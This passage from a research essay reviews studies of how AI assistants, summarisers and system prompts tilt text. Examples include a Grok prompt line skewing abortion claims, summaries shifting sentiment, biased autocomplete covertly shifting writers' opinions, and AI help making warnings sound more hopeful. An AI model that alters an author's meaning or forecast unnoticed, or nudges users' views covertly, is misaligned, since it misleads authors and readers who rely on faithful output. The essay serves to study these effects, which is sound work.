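Developers can change a system prompt much faster than they can retrain a model. In January 2026, for instance, OpenAI updated GPT-5.2 Instant's system prompt to make its default personality more conversational. A similar update could change an assistant's editing from one day to the next without the author noticing.

The best evidence of what a single line can do comes from the social network X. Its "Explain this post" feature has the chatbot Grok add context to other people's posts, using a prompt that is publicly available. In the paper that measured how models edit posts, Tsirtsis and colleagues also recreated this feature for posts about abortion:

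1. They took 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts from their collection of tweets. Every post was still online, and no two came from the same account.
2. They put each post's web address into the published prompt and sent it to the model grok-4-1-fast-reasoning, which could search X and the web.
3. Grok returned three one-sentence claims about each post. The researchers repeated this five times, which gave 78 × 3 × 5 = 1,170 claims.
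4. GPT-5.4 classified each claim as pro-choice, pro-life or neutral, after seeing five examples of each.

When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, more than half supported it and 4% opposed it.

Tsirtsis and colleagues summarised the difference in two measures:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

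opposition bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-choice post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-life post)

P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) is the probability that a claim is pro-life when the post is pro-life. Both measures would be zero if Grok treated the two sides alike. After allowing for repeated claims about the same post, the researchers estimated a support bias of 24 percentage points and an opposition bias of 4 points.

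These gaps could partly reflect the posts themselves. Perhaps the pro-life posts happened to contain statements that were easier to back up. To test whether X's instructions were responsible, the researchers kept the posts the same and changed the prompt.

The prompt contains four guidelines on what makes a good explanation, and the researchers left out one at a time. Including the first, which calls for only context and backstory, made Grok's claims more neutral, while including the fourth, which calls for relevant scientific studies, made them less neutral. The third calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives", where "based" is internet slang for being unapologetic about unfashionable opinions. Adding it to the other three produced many more pro-life claims and fewer pro-choice and neutral ones.

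| | Bias with all four guidelines | Increase due to the third guideline |
|---|---|---|
| Support | 24 points (9 to 38) | 20 points (11 to 28) |
| Opposition | 4 points (1 to 8) | 5 points (2 to 8) |

The ranges in brackets are 95% credible intervals, which have a 95% probability of containing the true value if the statistical model is right. Without the third guideline, neither bias was statistically significant.

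This is much stronger evidence of a cause than Vara's email, because only the prompt changed. It is still a small study of one model and one topic, and Grok was explaining posts, not editing them. The researchers also did not measure how the explanations affected readers.

The guideline tilted what Grok wrote about abortion without mentioning the topic. A general instruction to be hopeful could likewise affect forecasts its author never had in mind. But OpenAI paired its call for hope with a warning against sugar-coating, so the effect might be much smaller.

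The direction of a tilt could also vary by subject. An instruction to challenge mainstream views might make the context Grok adds to climate warnings more reassuring, since most scientists share the concern. The same instruction might make the context more alarming for a danger that most people ignore, though nobody has tested either case.

Outsiders could trace this tilt because they had the prompt. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that European Union law would help much with a more secretive company. They argue that it is unclear whether the EU's AI Act requires developers to test for such nudges or to disclose them.

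### What an author's own instruction can do

Tsirtsis and colleagues also found that an instruction can counteract a tilt. When they added a political viewpoint to the system prompt in their editing experiment, the edits' tilt in favour of abortion weakened and then reversed as the viewpoint became more conservative.

A specific viewpoint changed the edits where the standing instruction to keep the user's voice and meaning had not been enough. So an author who worries about softening should probably state the forecast instead of only asking a model to preserve it:

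> I think there is a 30% chance of this pandemic before 2050 if laboratories stay uninspected. Keep the number, the date and the condition, and don't add any reassurance.

Asking for a viewpoint may not work as well for most authors as it did for the researchers, who put the viewpoints in the system prompt rather than the chat. Under OpenAI's rules, a developer's instructions outrank a user's when the two conflict, so an author using an app with an upbeat system prompt might undo only part of its effect. Explicit requests have had mixed success in other experiments. Models that rewrote clinical documents still lost much of the original uncertainty even when researchers told them to preserve it.

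An instruction can also shift a model's writing too far, as the reversal on abortion shows. If an author tells a model only "I am pessimistic about pandemics", the model might change "a 30% chance" to "very likely".

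## How summaries and suggestions change what people think and do

Even if an author keeps a forecast intact during editing, a reader may later ask another model to summarise it, and the author doesn't control that summary. Most experiments on how summaries affect people concern shopping or health, so they are only indirect evidence about warnings of catastrophe.

### When a summary changes the tone

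Alessa, Somane and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, had six models summarise 1,000 news interviews from the American broadcasters NPR and CNN and 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. On average, 26.4% of summaries had a different label from the original.

The four older models that Alessa and colleagues tested changed the label of about 24% of the interviews and 20% of the reviews. Two newer models did worse on the interviews, with Gemma 3 27B changing the label of 42% and Qwen3-4B changing 46%.

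An early version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, gives the direction of each change for the four older models. These are the averages across those models, as shares of all summaries:

| Change of label | News interviews | Product reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Negative to neutral | 10.8% | 4.3% |
| Negative or neutral to positive | 2.8% | 3.9% |
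| Positive to neutral | 2.2% | 10.4% |
| Positive or neutral to negative | 8.0% | 1.4% |

Summaries of the interviews leaned slightly toward reassurance, with 13.6% rosier than the original and 10.2% bleaker. Summaries of the product reviews were more often bleaker than rosier, and about half of all the changes were from positive to neutral. That may be partly because most Amazon reviews are positive, which gives a model more praise than criticism to tone down.

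Some of these changes are probably labelling mistakes. In a check against the star ratings of 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini labelled 92% correctly. A changed label also doesn't always mean the summary is bad. In one review, a customer praised a tablet's apps, listed its faults and decided to return it. GPT-4o-mini labelled the review neutral and the summary negative, even though the summary included all three points.

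### Why people bought more

UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes a study of 70 people and products including headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading an AI summary of a review and in 52% after reading the original. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary. The study is best known for finding that people were 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary, but the difference is 32 percentage points, which means they were about 62% more likely in relative terms.

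This seems to contradict the table, in which the models toned down praise much more often than they added it, but the researchers deliberately chose summaries in which a model had wrongly turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one. Only about 4% of the review summaries in the table did that. If only those summaries affected shoppers, the average effect across all reviews would be about 1.2 percentage points (0.039 × 32), and the toned-down praise could cancel it out. The experiment therefore shows how much a badly distorted summary can matter, but not that summaries generally make people buy more.

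A summary that turned a bleak forecast into a hopeful one might also have a large effect on readers, though probably a smaller one than in the case of the shoppers. People who read about pandemics have often formed a view already, whereas the shoppers had little to go on except one stranger's opinion of a headlamp.

Summaries can also misrepresent a forecast by focusing on the start of a document. In about 10% of cases, the summary was noticeably closer in meaning to the first third of the source than to the middle third. This could happen to a report that opens with general remarks and doesn't give the forecast's probability until page six.

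The researchers tested 18 ways of reducing these problems, and none worked in every case. One was to tell the model to be an unbiased summariser and not to alter the sentiment. For Llama-3-8B, this reduced the share of interviews with a changed label from 21.9% to 21.0%, but raised the same share for reviews from 14.5% to 15.2%.

### Comparing models with journalists

One of the paper's reviewers objected that people might change the tone just as often when they write summaries. Alessa and colleagues agreed that their study couldn't settle this.

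Pastorino and Moosavi (2025), in *Frame In, Frame Out*, made such a comparison for a related property called framing. A summary is framed if it steers readers toward one interpretation of an event, for example by assigning blame or stressing one consequence. The researchers collected 15,499 one-sentence summaries of BBC articles, written by 27 systems ranging from small, early models to GPT-4 and Claude. Three OpenAI models voted on whether each summary was framed. An expert also labelled 320 of the summaries, agreeing with 77.8% of the "framed" verdicts and finding framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the models had passed as unframed. Pastorino and Moosavi used those figures to correct the totals:

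framing rate = 0.778 × share judged framed + 0.163 × share judged unframed

By this measure, people framed about 53% of their summaries of political news but only 31% of those about health and science, the lowest rate for any topic. Many of the larger models exceeded the human rate even on health and science. The comparison is imperfect because the expert checked only machine-written summaries, and the three models may make different mistakes when judging human ones.

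Pastorino and Moosavi recorded whether a summary was framed but not whether the framing was hopeful or alarming. In one of their examples, the human summary reported a study that found donkey, water buffalo and goat meat in burgers and sausages in South Africa. The model's summary called this a "growing scandal" and didn't mention the study. That is more alarming than the human summary, so a high framing rate is not evidence of softening. The high rate does suggest that larger models are more likely than journalists to add an interpretation to a story about a scientific risk.

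### Combining many opinions into one

A reader might also ask a model to summarise the views of a group of experts, and the closest evidence on this comes from hotel reviews. Quan and Shen (2026), in *Soft Deception by Design*, compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries for 905 American hotels with 96,630 guest reviews. On a sentiment scale from −1 to +1, the summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was about 0.2 for good hotels and as much as 0.45 for bad ones, so the hotels seemed more alike in the summaries than in the reviews.

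The way the study measured sentiment explains some of this. The scale stops at 1, so a hotel whose reviews average 0.8 can gain at most 0.2. A summary can also score near 1 by correctly reporting that most guests were happy, even if a few furious reviews pull down the average.

For a catastrophic risk, the most pessimistic forecasts may be the important ones. If nine analysts put the chance of a deadly pandemic at 2% and the tenth puts it at 40%, a summary saying that analysts consider it unlikely would be true of most of them, but readers wouldn't learn that one analyst disagrees sharply, or why.

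### Search summaries that stress benefits or harms

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, gave summaries a deliberate slant to see how people would respond. They showed 2,004 people mock pages of search results on debated health topics. Some pages had no AI summary, while others had one that stressed either benefits or harms. The table shows how far each kind of summary moved people compared with having no summary, measured in standard deviations:

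| Outcome | Summary of benefits | Summary of harms |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude to the issue | +0.25 | −0.27 |
| Intention to act | +0.09 | −0.21 |
| Support for related policies | +0.04 | −0.23 |

The two kinds of summary changed attitudes by about the same amount. Only the summaries of harms had a statistically significant effect on what people intended to do or which policies they supported. But when the researchers compared the two kinds directly, the differences between their effects were small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't show that alarm moves people to act more than reassurance does.

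These results suggest that if a model turned a summary of harms into one of benefits, readers' attitudes would differ by about half a standard deviation. Softening a 30% risk to 15% is a much smaller change and would presumably have a smaller effect. But the summaries of benefits had more influence on the attitudes and intentions of people who knew little about the topic, and few people know much about engineered viruses.

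### Suggestions that appear as people write

Arnold, Chauncey and Gajos (2018) studied autocomplete before chatbots were common, in *Sentiment Bias in Predictive Text Recommendations Results in Biased Writing*. They trained a simple phrase predictor on restaurant reviews, using equal numbers of reviews at each rating from one to five stars so that it wouldn't favour praise. They then had people compare 500 of its suggestions with what reviewers had written at the same points.

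Suggestions at the beginnings of sentences were still too positive. People judged them more positive than the original in 164 of 263 cases, and the difference was largest for reviews with few stars. Single-word suggestions showed no clear bias in either direction.

This predictor had never gone through preference training, so a writing tool can lean toward good news without such training. Arnold and colleagues weren't sure why theirs did, but they suggested that even one-star reviews contain pleasant phrases, such as a mention that a friend recommended the place, and that some begin with praise before complaining. Warnings about catastrophe may contain fewer such phrases for a model to learn from.

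In a second experiment, people wrote more positive reviews when the researchers skewed a phone keyboard's suggestions positive than when they skewed them negative. Because the study compared two skewed keyboards, it doesn't show how far either one moved people from what they would have written alone.

### When the writer's own opinion moves

*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) tested whether suggestions also change what writers believe. The study, from Mor Naaman's research group at Cornell University, later appeared in *Science Advances* in March 2026. In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about social issues, some with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had told to favour one side. Everyone then answered a survey about their own views.

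Both the writing and the survey answers moved toward the tool's position. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes shifted by roughly 0.5 points on a scale from 1 to 5, about an eighth of its range. It adds that people's views moved even when they didn't accept the suggested text.

Most participants didn't notice that the tool was biased. Warning them before or after they wrote didn't reduce the shift in their opinions. Williams-Ceci said this surprised the team, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions*.

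The issues in the study included the death penalty and voting rights for people with criminal convictions, which are mostly questions of values. Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes* notes that they also included fracking and genetically modified organisms. People's views on these two depend partly on how dangerous they think the technology is, so those views are closer to views about catastrophic risk.

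The shift is unlikely to be the same size with ordinary assistants, because the researchers slanted theirs on purpose. A forecaster who has already settled on 30% may also be harder to influence than someone who has never thought much about fracking. But if many forecasters used a tool that swayed them, their views could all drift in one direction, much as in the simulated network.

### Writing in response to suggestions

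*Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) examines how these changes come about. People wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a tool based on GPT-3 that offered a suggestion whenever they paused for about two seconds. The researchers had instructed the tool to be either critical of social media or positive about it. They interviewed 19 of the writers while replaying their sessions, and analysed the records of 1,291 sessions.

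The writers spent much of their effort reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them. Often they hadn't worked out their own ideas before a suggestion arrived, so they started from its idea and developed it in their own words. They still felt in full control because they could always edit the text. In AIhub's *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (2023), which describes an earlier experiment by the same group, Naaman said that writing with the tool "doesn't really feel like I'm being persuaded".

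When the tool suggested a topic, that topic was much more likely to appear in the final essay, even after the researchers accounted for text the writer had accepted directly. What writers already planned to say may partly explain this link, because the tool based its suggestions on what they had typed so far. For example, a writer who was about to discuss loneliness could have prompted a suggestion about it.

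Suggestions can influence a forecast this way because its author chooses which causes and conditions to mention. Suppose someone types "A pandemic could kill millions by 2050 unless" and the tool suggests "countries work together to share vaccines". The author may then write a paragraph about vaccines and never mention laboratory inspections. The paragraph would be in the author's own words, and the probability might be unchanged, but the forecast would now depend on a different condition. An author who writes down the condition before opening the tool is less exposed to this influence.

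### What blind readers thought of the writers

*How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* is the closest published experiment to a direct test of softening. In its main study, 1,501 British adults each wrote paragraphs about three political proposals, on subjects from immigration to climate policy. Claude, ChatGPT or DeepSeek then produced another paragraph from the writer's paragraph, from bullet points or from only a rating of how strongly the writer agreed. The writers could edit the result until it reflected their opinion. Another 10,017 people judged the paragraphs without knowing which ones a model had helped write.

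Here is how far the help moved readers' impressions of the writers, on scales from 0 to 100:

| Impression of the writer | Change with AI help |
|---|---|
| Optimistic | +9.6 |
| Hopeful | +9.1 |
| Confident | +7.8 |
| Extreme in their opinion | +4.5 |
| Fearful | −0.7 |
| Angry | −3.7 |

The first two rows are some of the best evidence that writing assistants make people sound more hopeful. All three models had broadly similar effects. Paragraphs that initially scored lowest on a quality tended to increase the most on it with help, so the assistants probably raised apparent optimism most for the least optimistic writers. Part of that pattern could come from chance errors in the ratings, as with the most extreme climate tweets.

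However, the writers also seemed more confident and more extreme, and hardly less afraid, which suggests that the model doesn't soften everything. A climate campaigner's paragraph could become more optimistic about solutions and firmer about the need for them, while readers still inferred the same danger. The readers rated the writers' optimism and emotions, but not how likely the writers thought any event was.

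The figures in the table also combine several kinds of help. Across the 20 qualities that readers rated on such scales, the change averaged 10.5 points when the model had only the agreement rating to work from, 6.0 when it improved a full paragraph, and 4.8 when it rewrote one. Asking for a polish is therefore likely to have a smaller effect than asking for a draft.

Writers could have corrected the paragraphs, but they edited only 23% of them, and most of their edits were minor. They preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. In just over half of those cases, they said it reflected their opinion better than their own paragraph did.

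In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some saw a warning that AI tends to change how a writer comes across, including by making their opinions seem more extreme. The warning had no reliable effect on how often they edited the AI's text or preferred it to their own. In another follow-up, the researchers told the models to preserve the writer's position, but this didn't significantly reduce how much more extreme the opinions seemed.

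In further tests with 8,798 people, readers trusted writers more when those writers had used AI, and AI-written text was more persuasive when the model had distorted the writer's views more. If that holds for forecasts, readers could be most convinced by the versions that stray furthest from what their authors meant.

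## What hopeful and alarming warnings do to the public

Röttger and colleagues found that help from a model made writers seem more optimistic. If warnings of catastrophe changed in the same way, that might affect how likely the public thinks the disaster is, how worried people feel, and what they do about it. These don't always go together. A smoker can know the odds of lung cancer without worrying or quitting, and a nervous flyer can be terrified of a crash while knowing that it is very unlikely.

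Psychologists have tested hopeful and alarming messages for years, mostly about the climate and more recently about AI. People wrote most of these messages, and the researchers decided how hopeful each one would be. The experiments therefore show the effects of framing, not the effects of writing with AI help, which may change several things in a text at once.

### A gloomy message in 63 countries

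The largest test involved 59,440 people. In *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024) randomly gave each person one of 11 messages or exercises about the climate or, as a control, a passage from *Great Expectations*. Readers of one deliberately gloomy message were told that if they worried mainly about melting glaciers and rising seas, they were "barely scratching the surface of what terrors are possible".

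Everyone then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share on social media a fact about eating less meat and dairy. Finally, they could have up to eight real trees planted. For each tree, they had to search a page of 60 numbers for those with an even first digit and an odd second digit.

| Outcome | Effect of the gloomy message | Most effective message or exercise |
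|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change (0–100) | None | Reading about recent disasters nearby (+2.3) |
| Support for climate policies (0–100) | None on average, but lower support among less convinced people | Writing a letter for a child to read as an adult (+2.6) |
| Willingness to share | 12.1% higher | The gloomy message |
| Trees planted | Fewer | None did better than the control |

In Scientific American, the researchers conclude that gloom can both discourage people from acting on their own and motivate them to spread the word.

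Despair is only one possible reason for the drop in tree planting. The letter and an appeal to work together also seemed to reduce planting, although neither was gloomy. The tasks that reduced planting were the ones that took longest, so people may have had less time left for the trees. Some negative effects remained after the researchers adjusted for time, which suggests that time was not the whole explanation.

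The study also can't show what softening the gloomy message would have done, because it compared that message with a passage of Dickens rather than a more hopeful account of the same facts.

Even the best messages usually have small effects. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026) tested ten well-known strategies on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and none raised donations. Changing the tone of one warning would therefore probably have little effect on what most readers do.

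### Imagining a good future or a bad one

Sinclair, Cosme and colleagues (2025) compared hope and gloom more directly in *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*. They tested 17 exercises on 7,624 American adults who believed in climate change. In four of the exercises, people imagined either themselves or a fictional character living in a bad future that could result from inaction or a good future that could result from action.

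Picturing themselves in the bad future raised people's intentions to act more than any other exercise. Picturing a character there also raised them, but neither version of the good future did. The most effective exercise made people angrier and more afraid and made the risk seem greater, but it did not make them think their actions would achieve more. The researchers measured only intentions, which people often fail to carry out. The bad future was preventable, so it was closer to a conditional forecast than to a prediction of certain disaster.

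The Psychologist, the British Psychological Society's magazine, describes three experiments on how a climate appeal should end. In the first two, people rated the risk from climate change at about 5.6 on a scale from 0 to 7 after a pessimistic ending and about 5.2 after an optimistic one. The third experiment, with 1,115 Americans, added a fatalistic ending with the claim that "it's too late to turn things around". People who read it agreed about as strongly as the others that their own actions influence climate change, which suggests that a single fatalistic message does not make people feel powerless.

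Hopeful messages can make people feel better without changing what they plan to do. Benoit, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Climate change hopefulness, anxiety, and behavioral intentions among adolescents*, showed American teenagers one of three videos of the same girl, each just under two minutes long. She described persuading the mayor to add bike lanes in the hopeful video, complained that nobody cares and said she didn't know what to do in the defeatist one, and talked about a favourite book in the third. The hopeful video made viewers feel more hopeful and more able to help, but none of the videos changed their intentions to act. On a longer questionnaire about hope, the defeatist video raised scores about as much as the hopeful one.

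A message its writer considers hopeful may not produce much hope. In *The Role of Fear, Hope, Message Fatigue, and Message Shocking Value*, an experiment on messages about testing wastewater for COVID-19, the hopeful message produced no statistically significant increase in hope compared with plain information.

Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2026) ran one of the few experiments on model-written messages. They gave 1,654 American parents either a factual climate report or an AI-generated letter from the future. Some of the letters appeared to come from the parent's own child. The letters made parents feel more empathy for future generations, but had no detectable effect on their support for climate policies or their donations. The study had no human-written letters for comparison, so it doesn't isolate the effect of using AI.

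### Hope and fear about AI

Americans already worry about AI, often about losing work to it. In an Annenberg Public Policy Center survey of 1,330 US citizens in February and March 2026, 41% of those with jobs were somewhat or very worried that they would lose their jobs or have their hours reduced because of AI.

Some critics say that talk of extinction from AI distracts people from its immediate harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read the headlines and opening lines of five news stories about AI as a threat to humanity, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none.

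In the first and third experiments, the headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 and 0.25 points on a five-point scale. People rated how likely AI was to "cause or be capable of causing" each problem, so their answers combined likelihood and capability. In the later experiments, participants therefore also rated separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter.

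The one hint of distraction came in the second experiment, where people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference was just short of statistical significance after correction for the number of tests. The larger third experiment found no such drop, and people in all its groups considered present harms more likely than existential ones. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that talk of extinction could still affect what institutions fund or regulate, even if it doesn't distract individuals.

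People wrote most of the messages, but these headlines are another exception. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ from one another only in content. Nobody read the originals for comparison, so any softening by ChatGPT would have gone unnoticed.

In *Is fear productive when communicating AI x-risk?*, Johanna describes an experiment that compared hope and fear more directly. For her master's dissertation at Oxford, she randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read one of three articles about AI catastrophe or no article. The frightening article covered only the dangers, the hopeful one stressed promising work to reduce them, and the mixed one moved from fear to hope.

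| Outcome | Result |
|---|---|
| How great the risk seems | Highest after the frightening article, then the mixed one, then the hopeful one |
| Support for a federal AI regulator | Higher after all three articles, with no reliable difference between them |
| Support for a six-month pause in AI development | Highest after the frightening article |
| Intention to read or talk about the risk | Slightly higher after the frightening and hopeful articles |

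The frightening article raised the share of people who called the risk extremely high from 2% to 9%. The hopeful article produced the highest average support for regulation, though the lead was small enough to be chance. Johanna attributes the hopeful article's result partly to readers finding it more credible and thinking regulation would work. She warns that the study was her first of this kind and tested too many things without firm hypotheses. The study also used only one article of each type, so some other difference between the texts could explain the results.

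A different kind of hope, that AI will help the environment, seems to reduce support for regulation. In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) gave 2,142 Americans either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. The positive messages made people more optimistic about that effect, less supportive of regulation and more supportive of subsidies for AI-enabled technology. In an earlier experiment by Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI*, people who read about AI as social progress supported it more than those who read about it as a Pandora's box.

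Johanna's hopeful article offered hope that people could reduce the danger, whereas Brodeur and colleagues' positive messages offered hope that AI itself would do good. An assistant could add either kind of hope to a warning. "Regulators can reduce this risk" gives readers a reason to support regulation, but "AI will probably bring great benefits" may give them a reason to oppose it.

### The case for more hope

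People who want more hopeful warnings argue that despair stops people from acting. *I have no future* makes this case against "climate doomism", the belief that it is too late to prevent an apocalyptic breakdown of the climate. It argues that doomism is unsupported by the science, damages mental health and makes social change less likely.

Campaigners have applied similar reasoning to AI. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about extinction have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and struggle to relate the danger to their own lives. It recommends talking about concrete, present harms. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises communicators to move away from stories of inevitable harm and explain how people can design AI to serve the public.

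Supporters of hopeful warnings also argue that people take a danger more seriously when they hear about a remedy, and that a warning without one frightens people without leading them to act. Benoit and colleagues cite research in which frightening messages could motivate people but risked paralysing those who doubted they could help.

Much of this is an argument against fatalism, and most bleak forecasts aren't fatalistic. A more hopeful account corrects the mistake of calling a climate apocalypse certain. But someone who puts the chance of a deadly pandemic at 30% has already said that it probably won't happen, and lowering the figure to 15% is a correction only if the evidence supports the lower number.

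The evidence that bleak warnings cause despair is also weaker than the argument suggests. The fatalistic ending didn't make people feel less able to influence the climate, the defeatist video didn't lower teenagers' intentions, and imagining a terrible future raised adults' intentions. But these were all single exposures, and someone who reads alarming news every day for years might respond differently. In the 63-country study, policy support also dropped among less convinced people, which suggests that gloom can put off some of the readers who most need persuading.

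A trial due to finish in January 2027 may help. *Climate Doom and Policy Support* (Bilén, Sundemo and Löfgren, 2025) registers a plan to study what Americans believe about the long-term effects of climate change and how they perceive scientific projections.

### The case against unrequested hope

The main objection to softening is that readers need the true odds to decide what a precaution is worth. Suppose a pandemic would cost $1 trillion and a $100 billion programme would halve its probability. If that probability is 30%, the programme lowers the expected damage by $150 billion (0.15 × $1 trillion), so it is worth the money. If an assistant has changed the figure to 15%, the programme seems to save only $75 billion, and a careful official would reject it. None of the experiments on hope and fear tested readers like this official, who may respond much more to the stated probability than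 to the mood of the warning.

Hope can also create a false sense of security. In *Views on climate change, climate action and mental health, in young people*, one participant said that people who hear a hopeful message may assume things are already improving and "feel less inclined to make changes themselves". Other participants said constant bad news made them want to give up. Troy, Norman and colleagues (2024) report in *Can you picture it?* that pessimistic messages raised people's intentions to act more than optimistic ones in some earlier experiments, while in others neither kind made much difference. Their own experiment on good and bad climate futures found both benefits and risks in positive messages. One risk is that readers who find a happy future unrealistic will silently argue with the message.

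Even if hopeful warnings work, there is another objection to assistants adding hope. A campaigner can choose to stress solutions, but if an assistant adds the hope and she doesn't notice, readers will credit her with a view she doesn't hold. The objection is weaker when she has read and approved the new version, unless she missed the change in the forecast.

### Adding a remedy without changing the odds

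An author can give readers a reason to act without making the danger seem less likely. The invented pandemic forecast from earlier could become:

> There is a 30% chance that a pandemic will kill more than 100 million people before 2050 if governments keep leaving virus laboratories uninspected. If they start inspections this year, I would put the chance at 20%.

The first probability is unchanged, and the second shows how much the remedy would help. Cutting the chance of 100 million deaths by ten percentage points would save 10 million lives on average. That is a strong reason for inspections, even though a large risk remains. The sentence in the hopeful edit, "Coordinated action can prevent this", includes no estimate of how much the risk would fall.

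The second number has to come from the author. An assistant could usefully ask for it, but inventing the 20% would add the assistant's own forecast. An author who thinks no remedy will work should be able to say so.

The most successful message in another large climate study was similar, though it contained no probabilities. Goldwert, Constantino and colleagues (2026), in *A megastudy of behavioral interventions*, tested 17 approaches on 31,324 Americans and measured support for climate campaigns, including whether people would write to their political representatives. The most consistently effective approach described successful campaigns and the happiness people can gain from taking part, and it raised support by up to 10 percentage points. The sample text credits activists with helping to win new climate policies but doesn't play down the threat. Another of the best approaches was more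 alarming, urging Americans to fight the pollution of their "sacred natural monuments" before it was too late.

There is less evidence on messages that combine a threat with a remedy. *Communicating the health implications of global environmental change*, a systematic review, found that health messages about the climate may raise hope when they describe a threat and then a response, but found little evidence that they do so more effectively than other messages.

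Adding a remedy may also make the danger seem smaller, even if the stated probability stays the same. Johanna's mixed article raised people's sense of the risk less than the purely frightening one did. That could be reasonable, since a risk that regulators can reduce is less likely to end in disaster if they act. Giving the probability of disaster with and without the remedy would at least let readers see how much difference the remedy makes.

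Offering a remedy can also change which policy people prefer. In a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely voters, reported in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority*, 57% supported banning a local data centre when the alternative was to build it with no AI-specific rules. Support fell to 38% when the alternative included mandatory safeguards. The institute campaigns for AI regulation, but the result fits Johanna's finding that people who felt more hopeful were less likely to support a pause. An author who wants a ban or a pause may therefore have good reason to leave out milder remedies, and an assistant that adds one could weaken support for the author's proposal.
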